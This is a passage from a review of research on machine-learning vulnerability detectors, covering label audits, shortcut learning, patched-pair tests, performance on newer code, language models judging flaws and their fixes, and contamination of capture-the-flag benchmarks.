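Li and colleagues' benchmark, BenchVul, seems to contradict the result that none of the 151 functions could be judged alone. It has 50 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions for each of the 25 types of weakness that the nonprofit MITRE lists as most dangerous. Seven researchers reviewed a random sample of 275 pairs and judged that 253 (92%) contained a genuine vulnerability that was labeled with the right type and self-contained within one function.

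Selection explains part of the difference. Risse and colleagues sampled at random, while Li and colleagues searched for self-contained examples. Li and colleagues started from seven datasets and used a language model to filter out irrelevant changes. The first author then picked pairs that met all three criteria. When they ran out of real examples, they had language models write new ones.

Such a search can succeed even if self-contained flaws are rare. Finding none among 151 is compatible with a true share of up to about 2%. Li and colleagues had about 100,000 pairs after removing duplicates within each dataset. If half of them had correct labels and 2% of those were self-contained, they would have had about 1,000 to choose from, not far short of the 1,250 BenchVul needed.

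The datasets also contain different kinds of flaws. Risse and colleagues audited datasets that consist mainly of C code, and they often saw memory errors, which tend to depend on sizes and pointers that come from elsewhere. Only 230 of BenchVul's pairs are in C or C++. Its weakness types include passwords written into the source code, which a reader can often spot without knowing the callers.

But selection can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also built a training set, TitanVul, by having language models search the same collection for genuine, self-contained fixes. The models kept 38,863 pairs, more than a third of what remained after deduplication within each dataset. The models may have made many mistakes, but the gap between a third and 2% suggests that the two teams meant different things by "self-contained".

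Their definitions support this. Li and colleagues required that a reader could understand the *fix* from the code of one function. BenchVul's reviewers also judged pairs that came with a weakness type and already had the first author's approval. Risse and colleagues required that a reader could detect the *vulnerability* without any outside information. For instance, if a fix adds a check for zero, its purpose is obvious to someone who sees both versions and the label "divide by zero", but someone who sees only the earlier version doesn't know whether zero can ever reach the division.

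Chen and colleagues' audit also suggests that the standard for a correct label affects the results. They judged 60% of DiverseVul's labels correct, even though they rejected any function that held only part of a flaw and didn't reveal it on its own. They evidently thought many of the functions they accepted contained a recognizable vulnerability, whereas Risse and colleagues found none in the same dataset that a reader could confirm without context. Having each team label the other's functions would separate the effect of how the functions were selected from the effect of the standard.

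## Experiments on what vulnerability detectors learn

Some detectors score very well even though the main datasets have wrong labels and missing context, so they must be picking up some useful clues. Researchers have looked for those clues by hiding part of the code from a detector, or by changing the code and checking whether the detector's answer changes.

### Word counts alone

Risse and colleagues trained a classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function, without any information about word order or code structure. They used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

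| Dataset | Share labeled vulnerable | F1 for flagging every function | F1 from word counts | Best published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The third column follows from the definition of F1. If a program flags every function, its recall is 1 and its precision is the share *p* of functions labeled vulnerable, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For Devign, *p* is 0.479, which gives an F1 of about 0.65.

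The word-count classifier's F1 on Devign is therefore unimpressive, since flagging every function as vulnerable scores higher. The best published F1 is only three points above that baseline. Accuracy is more informative here. Calling every function safe is correct for 52.1% of Devign, while the word-count classifier is correct for 63.2% and the best published detector for 67.6%. Word counts alone therefore achieve about 70% of the best detector's improvement over calling every function safe.

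On BigVul, word counts raise F1 from 0.09 to 0.86, so a high score there is not evidence that a detector can analyze code. But some of the clues in word counts may be legitimate, since a function that calls strcpy, which copies text without checking whether it fits, is more likely to overflow a buffer. And as Risse and colleagues concede, the leading detectors may not use the same clues. The low score on DiverseVul is equally limited evidence, because it rules out only clues that this classifier could exploit.

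### Rewrites that keep the meaning

To find out what a detector relies on, researchers have to change its input. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested six detectors, all of them language models pretrained on large amounts of code. Five came from a public leaderboard for Devign, where they ranked between 1st and 12th. Risse and Böhme trained all six further on Devign and on the dataset from VulDeePecker.

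They wrote ten rewrites that change a function's text but not whether it is vulnerable, such as renaming the function, reordering its parameters, or adding a comment or code that never runs. An eleventh option applied one of the ten at random to each function. Their first algorithm measures how a detector's score changes in three situations:

1. Train on the original code and test on rewritten code.
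2. Apply the same rewrite to the training and test code.
3. Apply one rewrite to the training code and a different one to the test code.

| Training code | Test code | Change in accuracy on Devign | Change in F1 on VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Rewritten | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Rewritten | Same rewrite | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
| Rewritten | Different rewrite | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

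The 2.5 points that the rewrites took off accuracy on Devign were more than a fifth of the detectors' advantage over calling every function safe. The detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy on the original code. Calling every function safe would give 54.4%, because 45.6% of the functions in this version of Devign are labeled vulnerable.

The averages also combine rewrites with very different effects. Adding whitespace or renaming things lowered scores by about a point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered them by 2 to 11 points, depending on the detector, and adding a second function and a call to it lowered them by 2 to 18.

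Training on a rewrite helped only against that same rewrite. This makes sense because if every training function has an added comment, the comment is equally common in vulnerable and safe functions, and the detector learns that it predicts nothing. But this doesn't teach the detector to ignore parameter order, which is still a useful clue if it happens to correlate with the labels. The extra loss in the last row may arise because the training code now looks less like the test code, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

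Risse and Böhme also trained detectors on a random mix of rewrites that left out the one used in the test. This recovered part of the lost accuracy. But several of the rewrites resemble each other, so the detectors may not have learned anything more general.

When a detector changes its answer after such a rewrite, it either relied on something irrelevant to the vulnerability or handled unnatural code poorly. Risse and Böhme checked the second possibility with a simple statistical model that measures how predictable code is. Renaming the parameters was the only rewrite that made the code less predictable, so unnatural code is unlikely to explain most of the losses. An unchanged answer proves much less, since a program that flags every function would never change its answer.

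### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

That program gets exactly one function right in each pair of vulnerable and patched versions, so testing on such pairs exposes it. For their second algorithm, Risse and Böhme took the functions labeled vulnerable in Devign and added the patched version of each, which produced VulnPatchPairs, a dataset of about 26,200 functions. They trained the six detectors on either Devign or VulnPatchPairs and tested each on both.

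| Trained on | Tested on | Average accuracy | Range across six detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | Devign | 65.7% | 63–69% |
| Devign | Pairs | 43.4% | 29–53% |
| Pairs | Pairs | 59.8% | 57–62% |
| Pairs | Devign | 55.9% | 55–58% |

Risse and Böhme conclude that detectors trained on Devign can't distinguish vulnerable functions from their patched versions. A detector that can't tell them apart should score about 50%, which fits the three detectors that scored between 50% and 53% but not CodeBERT, which scored 29.4%. To score that low, CodeBERT must have labeled the vulnerable version safe and the patched version vulnerable in at least 41% of the pairs, so it could evidently tell many of the versions apart.

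It isn't clear what CodeBERT was reacting to. Risse and Böhme copied the vulnerable versions from Devign but extracted the fixed ones from the projects' repositories, so formatting differences might have contributed. However, adding whitespace had hardly affected the detectors in the earlier test.

Wrong labels also limit the scores. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions labeled vulnerable and could confirm only 68. If the other 32% of pairs contain no vulnerability, a perfect detector would call both versions safe and score about 84% overall. That is still far above 50%, so wrong labels can't explain the results of detectors trained on Devign.

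Training on the pairs raised accuracy on new pairs to about 60%, so the functions contain some evidence of whether a fix is present. But the same detectors scored only 55.9% on Devign, where calling every function safe scores 54.4%, so what they learned from the pairs helped little on ordinary functions.

A detector that got most pairs right must be using something that the fixes changed. That could still be a superficial clue, such as the extra "if" that fixed functions tend to contain. A detector that fails on pairs might be useful for choosing which functions to review, since complicated code that handles memory is risky both before and after a fix. But a developer can't use its alarm to determine whether a particular flaw is still there. Newer general-purpose models can fail in the same way, as GPT-5.2 did in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test.

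### Layout, names and control flow

*Broken Promises* (Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a detector being right for the wrong reason. The detector LineVul correctly flagged a function from the PHP programming language as vulnerable. The flaw was that the function converted a value to a number without checking its type, but LineVul gave the most weight to a harmless line that created a matrix of zeros. The tokens "float", "{{" and "}}" from that line occurred together in 198 vulnerable functions in the training data and only 67 safe ones. When Imgrund and colleagues rewrote the numbers in an equivalent form and slightly changed the layout, LineVul classified the function as safe.

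To measure this effect across BigVul, they applied three kinds of changes to the test functions. The first changed only spaces and line breaks, reformatting the code in the style of a large project such as Chromium. The second also removed comments and gave every variable a random name. The third, obfuscation, also renamed functions, added unnecessary statements and disguised numbers, which changed the control flow (the order in which a program runs its instructions).

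The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: vulnerable functions flagged and safe functions cleared. Guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Original code | Chromium style | Random names | Obfuscated | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 94.6% | 59.2% | 50.7% | 53.6% | 59.1% |
| LineVul | 93.1% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 52.1% | 58.7% |
| LineVul trained on reformatted code | 83.6% | 68.7% | 55.8% | 57.3% | 67.5% |
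| ReVeal | 63.6% | 63.6% | 62.3% | 50.5% | 64.2% |

The language models CodeT5+ and LineVul lost about 35 points when only the code's layout changed. ReVeal, which analyzes a graph of the code's structure, lost none. The language models seemed far better than ReVeal on the original code but were slightly worse after reformatting.

The last column comes from causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from mere correlations. The aim is to estimate what the detector would predict from the parts of the code that matter, *C*, if style, names and other irrelevant features *a* could no longer influence the result:

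P(vulnerable | do(C)) ≈ Σ P(a) × P(vulnerable | C, a)

Imgrund and colleagues average the detector's predictions over different versions of a function, giving more weight to versions to which a language model assigns a higher probability, and then score the average. This estimate of the detector's skill depends on which versions they include, so it is not definitive.

The loss from reformatting is the strongest evidence in this experiment, because the position of a line break doesn't make C code vulnerable. The results for renamed variables are harder to interpret, because a name such as "length" can help a reader understand the code. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that removing names can remove relevant information.

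The importance of layout may be specific to BigVul. Risse and Böhme had found that adding whitespace made almost no difference on Devign, even for CodeBERT, the model LineVul is based on. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that layout likely matters because, when projects contribute different shares of vulnerable functions, a project's coding style becomes a clue to the label.

They also tested a simple repair by putting all the training code into one style. LineVul then did better on reformatted code, but it still scored 15 points higher on the original layout, so the repair didn't remove the shortcut completely. More importantly, the repair helped on a separate dataset of vulnerabilities from Chromium and Debian, where the original LineVul scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the version trained on reformatted code scored 64%.

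### Removing only the flaw

A good detector should ignore irrelevant rewrites of the code but respond when the flaw is removed. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) tested for both on the same code. It used SARD, a public collection of programs with known flaws, because comments in the code mark each flaw and explain how to fix it. In one example, a program reserves 10 bytes of memory and then copies ten integers into it, which takes more than 10 bytes. The fix is to reserve enough space for ten integers.

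Das and colleagues wrote rules to find the ten most common types of flaw in SARD, which occur in 6,525 files. Their software then made some edits that kept the flaw and others that removed it. They checked a random sample of 363 files by hand to see whether the edits had worked.

Das and colleagues edited vulnerable code and checked whether five detectors, including LineVul and ReVeal, changed their answers. The answer changed for about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw and about 16% of those that removed it. The detectors therefore still answered "vulnerable" about 84% of the time after the flaw was removed, so in most cases their answers didn't depend on it. Testing only with edits that kept the flaw would have made the detectors seem very reliable.

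A separate test added irrelevant code, such as a print statement, an unused variable, or a condition that can never be true ("if (5 != 5) return;"). The recall of detectors that analyze code as a graph fell by up to 29%. Spaces and line breaks don't affect a graph, but an extra statement does, so ReVeal's stability under reformatting doesn't show that graph-based detectors avoid shortcuts in general.

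If a detector kept its answer after the first kind of edit and changed it after the second, that would be good evidence that it had recognized the flaw. The evidence would cover only the types of flaws tested, and programs written to demonstrate flaws may be easier to judge than ordinary software. A failure would be more conclusive because the programs are short and their flaws are clearly marked, unless the programs contain other flaws that the edits left in place.

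### Pointing at the vulnerable lines

Another approach leaves the code alone and asks which lines influenced the detector's answer. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, trained three language models on each of three datasets and tested the resulting nine detectors on BigVul. They used several explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, and gave every line a relevance *r* between 0 and 1. They then compared this with *g*, which is 1 for the lines marked as vulnerable and 0 for all others:

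alignment = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

The sums run over all lines of a function. An alignment of 1 means the detector relied only on the vulnerable lines. If the detector misses the vulnerability, the alignment counts as 0.

CodeT5-Small, trained and tested on BigVul, had an F1 of 0.93 but an alignment of only 0.08–0.12, depending on the explanation method. CodeBERT trained on Devign had about the same alignment with an F1 of 0.13, slightly above the 0.10 it would get by flagging every function. So the detector with the high F1 relied on the vulnerable lines no more than one that could barely classify the functions.

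CodeBERT correctly flagged one function that uses strcpy to copy a name without checking its length. But it gave high relevance to other lines, especially one that calls memcpy, which copies a set number of bytes. Pintore and colleagues suggest that CodeBERT had learned to associate memcpy with vulnerabilities, because memcpy occurs in 766 of the 10,018 vulnerable functions in their Devign data and strcpy in only 36. This is plausible, but establishing it would also require the counts for safe functions. If memcpy also occurred in about 8% of the safe functions, it would not help to distinguish the two groups.

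Low alignment is also weaker evidence against the detectors than it looks. Suppose a function has 20 lines, one of them vulnerable, and a detector gives that line a relevance of 1 and every other line 0.2. The detector has clearly picked out the right line, but its alignment is only 1/(1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 0.21. Also, 426 of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable test functions were too long for the detectors and were cut off after the beginning, so some of the vulnerable lines may have been missing from the input.

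Imgrund and colleagues ran a similar test and compared the results with chance. Given functions known to be vulnerable, LineVul ranked a vulnerable line first 40% of the time, compared with 27% for a random order. CodeT5+ did so 39% of the time, which rose to 45% when they put the code into Chromium's style, although its ability to classify functions collapsed. They suggest that CodeT5+ relies on the right parts of the code but still misclassifies the functions.

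Both studies depend on explanation methods, which often disagree, and on BigVul's unreliable labels. If an explanation highlights the wrong line, the detector may have used a shortcut, or the explanation may be wrong. Highlighting the right line doesn't necessarily mean the detector detects the flaw itself, since it may flag every call to strcpy, including safe ones. These tests are therefore weaker evidence of shortcuts than the experiments that change the code.

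### VISION's counterfactual pairs

The obvious fix is to train detectors on pairs of functions that differ only in whether they contain a flaw. Real pairs are scarce, so *VISION* (Egea, Halder and Dutta, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o-mini to create them by making small edits that turned safe functions into vulnerable ones, or vice versa. These edited versions, called counterfactuals, are meant to teach a detector which differences in code make a function vulnerable, whereas Risse and Böhme's rewrites show it which differences to ignore.

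Egea and colleagues studied one type of flaw, the failure to check input properly, using a graph-based detector with the design introduced in the Devign paper. Their final dataset has 13,778 original functions and the same number of counterfactuals. They trained the detector on different mixes of the two and tested it on the same set each time, which contained both versions of each function.

| Training mix | Accuracy | Pairs with both versions right |
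|---|---|---|
| Original functions only | 51.8% | 4.5% |
| 90% original, 10% counterfactual | 86.7% | 74.1% |
| 60% original, 40% counterfactual | 97.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% original, 50% counterfactual | 96.0% | 95.8% |

These gains are large, but the test set has an artefact of its own. Only 429 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions in the full dataset are real, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the other 13,349. The proportions are reversed among the safe functions. If the test set has the same proportions, a detector that only recognized GPT-4o-mini's edits and called every edited function vulnerable would classify 96.9% of functions correctly. It would also get 96.9% of the pairs right, slightly more than VISION's best result.

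The edits might be easy to recognize. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini added a parameter called "user_input" and a comment that begins "Introduced vulnerability". The comment may disappear when the software converts the code into a graph, but the new parameter would remain.

Egea and colleagues' training method offers some protection against this shortcut. They balanced the training mixes by repeating the rarer kinds of examples, which were real vulnerable functions and edited safe ones. In an evenly balanced mix, an edit doesn't reveal the label. However, each rare kind has only a few hundred different examples, so a detector could memorize those and treat all other edited functions as vulnerable.

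The published scores don't show whether VISION's detector relies on that strategy or has real skill. Reporting the score separately for the real vulnerable functions would help, but a test set with a tenth of the data contains only about 43 of them. A better test would pair real vulnerable functions with their developers' fixes, all from projects outside the training data. If the detector got most of those pairs right, GPT-4o-mini's editing habits could not be the reason.

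## Vulnerability detectors tested on other and newer code

Researchers have used three kinds of test to find out whether detectors depend on the quirks of one dataset. The first trains a detector on one dataset and tests it on another, which changes the code, the labeling rules and the share of vulnerable functions together. The second tests it on a project that supplied no training code, which removes clues such as coding style but can keep the labeling rules. The third uses vulnerabilities disclosed after the training data was collected, which the detector can't have seen. Most studies combine these tests, so a drop in score rarely has a single cause.

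The effect of one cause, a lower share of vulnerable functions, can be calculated, though. If a study reports recall, precision and the share of vulnerable functions *b*, the false-alarm rate follows:

false-alarm rate = recall × b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision

Recalculating F1 with the new *b* but the original recall and false-alarm rate gives the F1 expected if only the rarity of functions labeled vulnerable had changed. If the measured F1 is lower than this, the detector has become worse at separating those functions from the rest.

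### How much of the early drops rarity explains

Saikat Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, built the ReVeal dataset from security fixes in Chromium and Debian. It has about 18,000 functions, 9% of them vulnerable. They tested four published detectors on it and on the public part of Devign. On average, F1 fell by 73% of its original value when they used the detectors as trained, and by 54% when they retrained the detectors on the new data.

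Partha Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* that real users scan whole projects, not just the files around a fix. Their dataset, Real-Vul, takes the ten projects with the most vulnerabilities in BigVul and adds the rest of each project's code. The test set has 1,110 vulnerable functions and 913,249 others. The vulnerable functions were all fixed later than those in the training set.

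In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) focused on the labels. Their dataset, PrimeVul, merges four older ones and removes exact copies. It labels a function vulnerable only if a security fix changed that function and no other, or if the CVE description points to it. When they checked samples by hand, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The test set is the newest tenth of the data, with 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions.

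The table follows one detector through each study. StarCoder2 is a general code model that Ding and colleagues trained to detect vulnerabilities.

| Detector and new test | Share vulnerable, old and new | Original F1 | F1 from rarity alone | Measured F1 | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker on ReVeal | 31%, 9% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| LineVul on Real-Vul | 6%, 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
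| StarCoder2 on PrimeVul | 6%, 3% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The rarity of vulnerable functions in Real-Vul explains about half of LineVul's drop in performance and about a fifth of VulDeePecker's and StarCoder2's. VulDeePecker's recall fell from 84% to 14%, and StarCoder2's from about 70% to 2%, which a change in the proportion of vulnerable functions can't cause. LineVul's recall rose from 84% to 90%, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 0.2% to more than 10%, producing 114,629 false alarms. Its recall may also be inflated, since Real-Vul takes its vulnerable functions from BigVul and LineVul had already trained on most of BigVul.

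The detectors' original scores may never have measured the ability to recognize flaws. After VulDeePecker's preprocessing, 67% of its original data were duplicates. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had exact copies in the training data, and many of the labels were wrong. Part of the drop in scores on other and newer code therefore comes from losing points that the detectors had gained from copies and labeling quirks.

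None of the three studies isolates these causes. The ReVeal experiment replaced partly artificial code with real code, reduced duplication and made vulnerabilities rarer, but kept random splits. Real-Vul kept BigVul's vulnerable examples, removed contradictory labels, added whole codebases and put the data in time order. PrimeVul changed the handling of duplicates, labels, class balance and time order all at once.

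### What retraining recovers

Retraining on the new data helped somewhat, but F1 stayed at or below 0.20 for all three detectors in the table, which suggests that a mismatch between datasets was not the only problem. Saikat Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a new detector, also called ReVeal, that reached 0.41 on their dataset, where flagging everything scores 0.17. On the Devign data it scored 0.64, hardly more than the 0.62 for flagging everything.

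Ding and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate. They set each detector's alarm threshold so that it flagged at most 0.5% of safe functions, then counted the vulnerable functions it missed. StarCoder2 found 31% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul, but only 3% in PrimeVul, or 10% after retraining. Random flagging would find 0.5%, so the retrained detector did better than chance but still missed 90% of the vulnerable functions.

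Vulnerable functions are also rare in PrimeVul's training data, so Ding and colleagues tried penalizing missed vulnerabilities more heavily. This raised the F1 of the model UniXcoder slightly, but the model still missed around 90% of vulnerabilities at the same threshold. The trained models may have learned something fairly simple. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) found that a classifier using only code metrics, which are simple measurements of a function's code, reached an F1 of 0.20 on PrimeVul, while five trained code models scored between 0.17 and 0.21.

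LineVul's F1 of 0.20 on Real-Vul is harder to interpret. When Partha Chakraborty and colleagues retrained it on data in their natural proportions, it classified every function as safe. When they retrained it on equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions, recall was 99% and precision 11%, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A detector with those rates would be excellent, and its F1 would be low only because about one function in 800 is vulnerable.

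But the study also reports an AUC of 51% for this detector. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random vulnerable function above a random safe one, so 51% is close to guessing. With 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, AUC must be at least 98%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Even if the high recall is correct, the detector could be relying on formatting to tell the functions apart. The vulnerable functions appear to come from BigVul and the others from fresh copies of each project, so the two groups might be formatted differently.

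### Training data compared on one balanced test

Half of the functions in BenchVul are vulnerable, which avoids the problem of vulnerable functions being rare. Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder separately on several other balanced datasets and measured its accuracy on held-out functions from the training dataset and on BenchVul.

| Training data | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul |
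|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 |
| SafeCoder | 0.713 | 0.716 |
| All public datasets combined | 0.556 | 0.647 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 |

The version trained on BigVul flagged 91% of BenchVul's vulnerable functions but also 87% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Differences in programming language don't explain this, because accuracy was still only 0.552 on BenchVul's C and C++ functions.

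TitanVul, the training set that Li and colleagues cleaned with language models, gave the opposite pattern. Accuracy was 18 points higher on BenchVul, the supposedly harder test, than on TitanVul's own test set. Good training data alone can't make a model better on unfamiliar functions than on familiar ones, so BenchVul must be easier. This is plausible, since Li and colleagues chose its examples for being clear and self-contained. The gap between the two columns therefore depends on how hard each test is, which makes it a poor measure of overfitting.

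Comparing the rows makes more sense because they share one test. On C and C++ code, the version trained on TitanVul found 56% of vulnerable functions with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, while the BigVul version found 99% with a false-alarm rate of 88%. Cleaning evidently helped, and training on TitanVul also gave a score 12 points higher than training on the uncleaned combination of all the public datasets. However, BenchVul isn't fully independent of TitanVul, because both draw on the same seven sources, and Li and colleagues removed duplicates but did not separate the two by project or date. The benefit also depended on the model, as CodeBERT trained on TitanVul scored 0.504.

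Li and colleagues then added 100 synthetic vulnerable functions to TitanVul for each of the 25 weakness types, and UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose to 0.874. But the same generator had also filled the gaps in BenchVul. It uses one language-model agent to invent a scenario, a second to write vulnerable code for it, a third to repair the code and a fourth to review the result. A detector trained on the generator's output could learn how these agents write code.

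Code comments might give detectors a very easy shortcut. Under the generator's instructions, the repairing agent must explain each fix in a comment, while the agent that writes the vulnerable code must not mention the flaw. These comments would identify the safe version unless Li and colleagues stripped them. For passwords written into source code, the combined datasets had only 21 real examples, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 pairs for this weakness must be synthetic. Accuracy on this weakness rose from 0.60 to 0.83.

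Accuracy improved for nearly all weakness types, presumably including those with enough real examples to need no synthetic test pairs. This is some evidence that the gain isn't entirely an artefact. Scoring the real pairs separately would show how much of the rise from 0.767 to 0.874 carries over to human-written code.

### Vulnerabilities disclosed after training

BenchVul's real examples are no newer than the datasets it draws on. Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, built a test called VentiVul from 200 CVEs disclosed from May 2025 onward, half in Linux and half in Chromium. They inspected each fix by hand and collected all 13,326 functions in the affected files, including 263 patched pairs. They then tested ReVeal and LineVul, each trained on four older datasets: Juliet, Devign, BigVul and ICVul, which is based on security fixes and is newer than the other three.

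A CVE counts as detected if the detector flags at least one of its vulnerable functions. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. The first row shows results for a program that flags every function.

| Detector (training data) | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 | CVEs detected | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.039 | 100% | 0% |
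| ReVeal (Juliet) | 62% | 54% | 0.040 | 63% | 4.6% |
| ReVeal (Devign) | 99% | 90% | 0.039 | 99% | 0.8% |
| ReVeal (BigVul) | 24% | 8% | 0.087 | 27% | 5.3% |
| ReVeal (ICVul) | 94% | 95% | 0.035 | 95% | 0% |
| LineVul (Juliet) | 81% | 71% | 0.044 | 82% | 1.5% |
| LineVul (Devign) | 100% | 99% | 0.039 | 100% | 0% |
| LineVul (BigVul) | 35% | 18% | 0.069 | 38% | 2.3% |
| LineVul (ICVul) | 65% | 58% | 0.043 | 73% | 5.3% |

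The F1 scores are very low partly because only about 2% of the functions are vulnerable. Even a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would have an F1 of about 0.41. The second and third columns are more informative. Six of the eight detectors flagged safe functions nearly as often as vulnerable ones. The two trained on BigVul did better, flagging vulnerable functions two or three times as often as safe ones, but they still missed most of the vulnerable ones.

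When trained on BigVul, LineVul detected 76 of the 100 Chromium CVEs and none of the Linux ones. When trained on ICVul, it detected 50 in Chromium and 96 in Linux. The reversal suggests the detector relied more on which project the code came from than on the flaws, which fits the earlier evidence that coding style can act as a clue.

Lu and Lagaisse also tested four open language models, all released before May 2025, without training them further. Each cell shows the F1 score, the share of CVEs detected, and the share of pairs the model got right. Unreadable answers count as wrong.

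| Language model | Plain question | With solved examples | With a checklist of what to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.037, 9%, 3.0% | 0.030, 7.5%, 2.7% | 0.030, 14.5%, 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.043, 34%, 5.7% | 0.036, 7.5%, 1.5% | 0.049, 23.5%, 4.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.031, 5%, 1.1% | 0.008, 1%, 0.4% | 0.014, 7.5%, 1.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.041, 20%, 4.2% | 0.054, 46%, 5.8% | 0.047, 8.5%, 1.5% |

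These results are weak evidence of what language models can do at their best. The models were small and had to reply with only a label in a fixed format, and Qwen3 ran with its reasoning mode off.

Lu and Lagaisse didn't run the same test on older Linux and Chromium vulnerabilities, so the poor results also can't be attributed to the newness of the code. In their other experiments, detectors failed just as badly on old code. LineVul trained on BigVul had an F1 of 0.91 on BigVul, but 0.13 on ICVul, 0.02 on Devign and 0 on Juliet. A decent score on another dataset can also be misleading. LineVul trained on Devign scored 0.56 on ICVul by flagging almost everything, which produces a decent F1 when about 40% of the functions are vulnerable.

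### Newer language models on patched pairs

Much stronger models still had trouble with patched pairs in 2026. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven language models on six sets of pairs, and no model got more than about 25% of the pairs right in any set. The table gives their results on the largest sample, 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. In a reversed pair, the model cleared the vulnerable version and flagged the fixed one.

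| Model | Vulnerable version flagged | Fixed version flagged | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 25% | 4% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 18% | 2% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84% | 72% | 17% | 5% | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 56% | 21% | 11% | 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 11% | 2% | 9 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 51% | 45% | 10% | 3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76% | 73% | 8% | 6% | 3 |

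The net score is the share of pairs a model labels correctly minus the share it labels in reverse, a measure that *AEGIS* (2026) also uses. It equals recall minus the false-alarm rate on fixed functions, so neither the base rate nor flagging every function can raise it. By this measure, all seven models could tell a flaw from its fix, but only slightly. Of 68 models, including 61 smaller open ones, 37 had net scores statistically indistinguishable from zero.

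Models have made little progress on this task. GPT-4 got 13% of PrimeVul's pairs right in 2024. In the 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9%, GPT-5.2 got 8% and Grok 4.3 got 18%, while Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got 17%. Contamination is unlikely to explain the low scores, since having seen these public pairs in training should have raised them.

The functions contain information that the models' answers don't reflect. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the internal activations of open models. When the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function had nearly the same length, a typical probe ranked the vulnerable one higher in 78% of pairs. In the six models where they compared the two methods directly, the models' own answers ranked it higher in only 50–57% of pairs. But when a fix removed code instead of adding it, the typical probe fell to 55%. It had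 mostly learned to recognize added code, which often accompanies a fix but doesn't prove that a function is safe.

The highest achievable score is also unclear. Nobody measured how well people do on these pairs, and the label audits suggest that many can't be decided from one function alone. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one much higher result, 64% on 435 PrimeVul pairs, from a multi-agent system that first writes down how the code should behave. The low scores therefore apply to a single model that sees one function and gives a verdict. An agent that can read the calling code and run the program has a different task and may do much better.

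## Testing whether agents remember capture-the-flag challenges

CTF challenges avoid the labeling problems of vulnerability datasets, but contamination can still inflate scores. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data of commercial models, so they have to infer from a model's behavior whether it trained on the solutions and how much that raised its score.

### How solutions get into training data

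After a competition, players often publish write-ups that explain the key steps of each solution. NYU CTF Bench, a widely used benchmark, collects challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and a public Python package gives access to all of its flags. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) notes that GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to April 2024, so both models could have seen solutions to any of these challenges.

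Filtering training data for quality can increase a model's exposure to leaked benchmark questions. Many developers keep only the documents that a quality classifier rates highest, and *Gaperon* (2025) found that some of these classifiers also rate benchmark questions highly. If a filter keeps the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, the question's share of the training data grows 20-fold.

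New benchmarks can have the same problem if they reuse old challenges. In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) put 40 vulnerable web services in one environment so that agents have to choose their own targets, but they took the challenges from existing collections, including nine from NYU CTF Bench and seven from Hack The Box, a training site. According to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), another project, CHECKMATE, excluded Hack The Box because so many write-ups are public. Keeping a benchmark private doesn't fully solve the problem. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a private test built from public sources, such as vulnerability reports, is exposed from the start.

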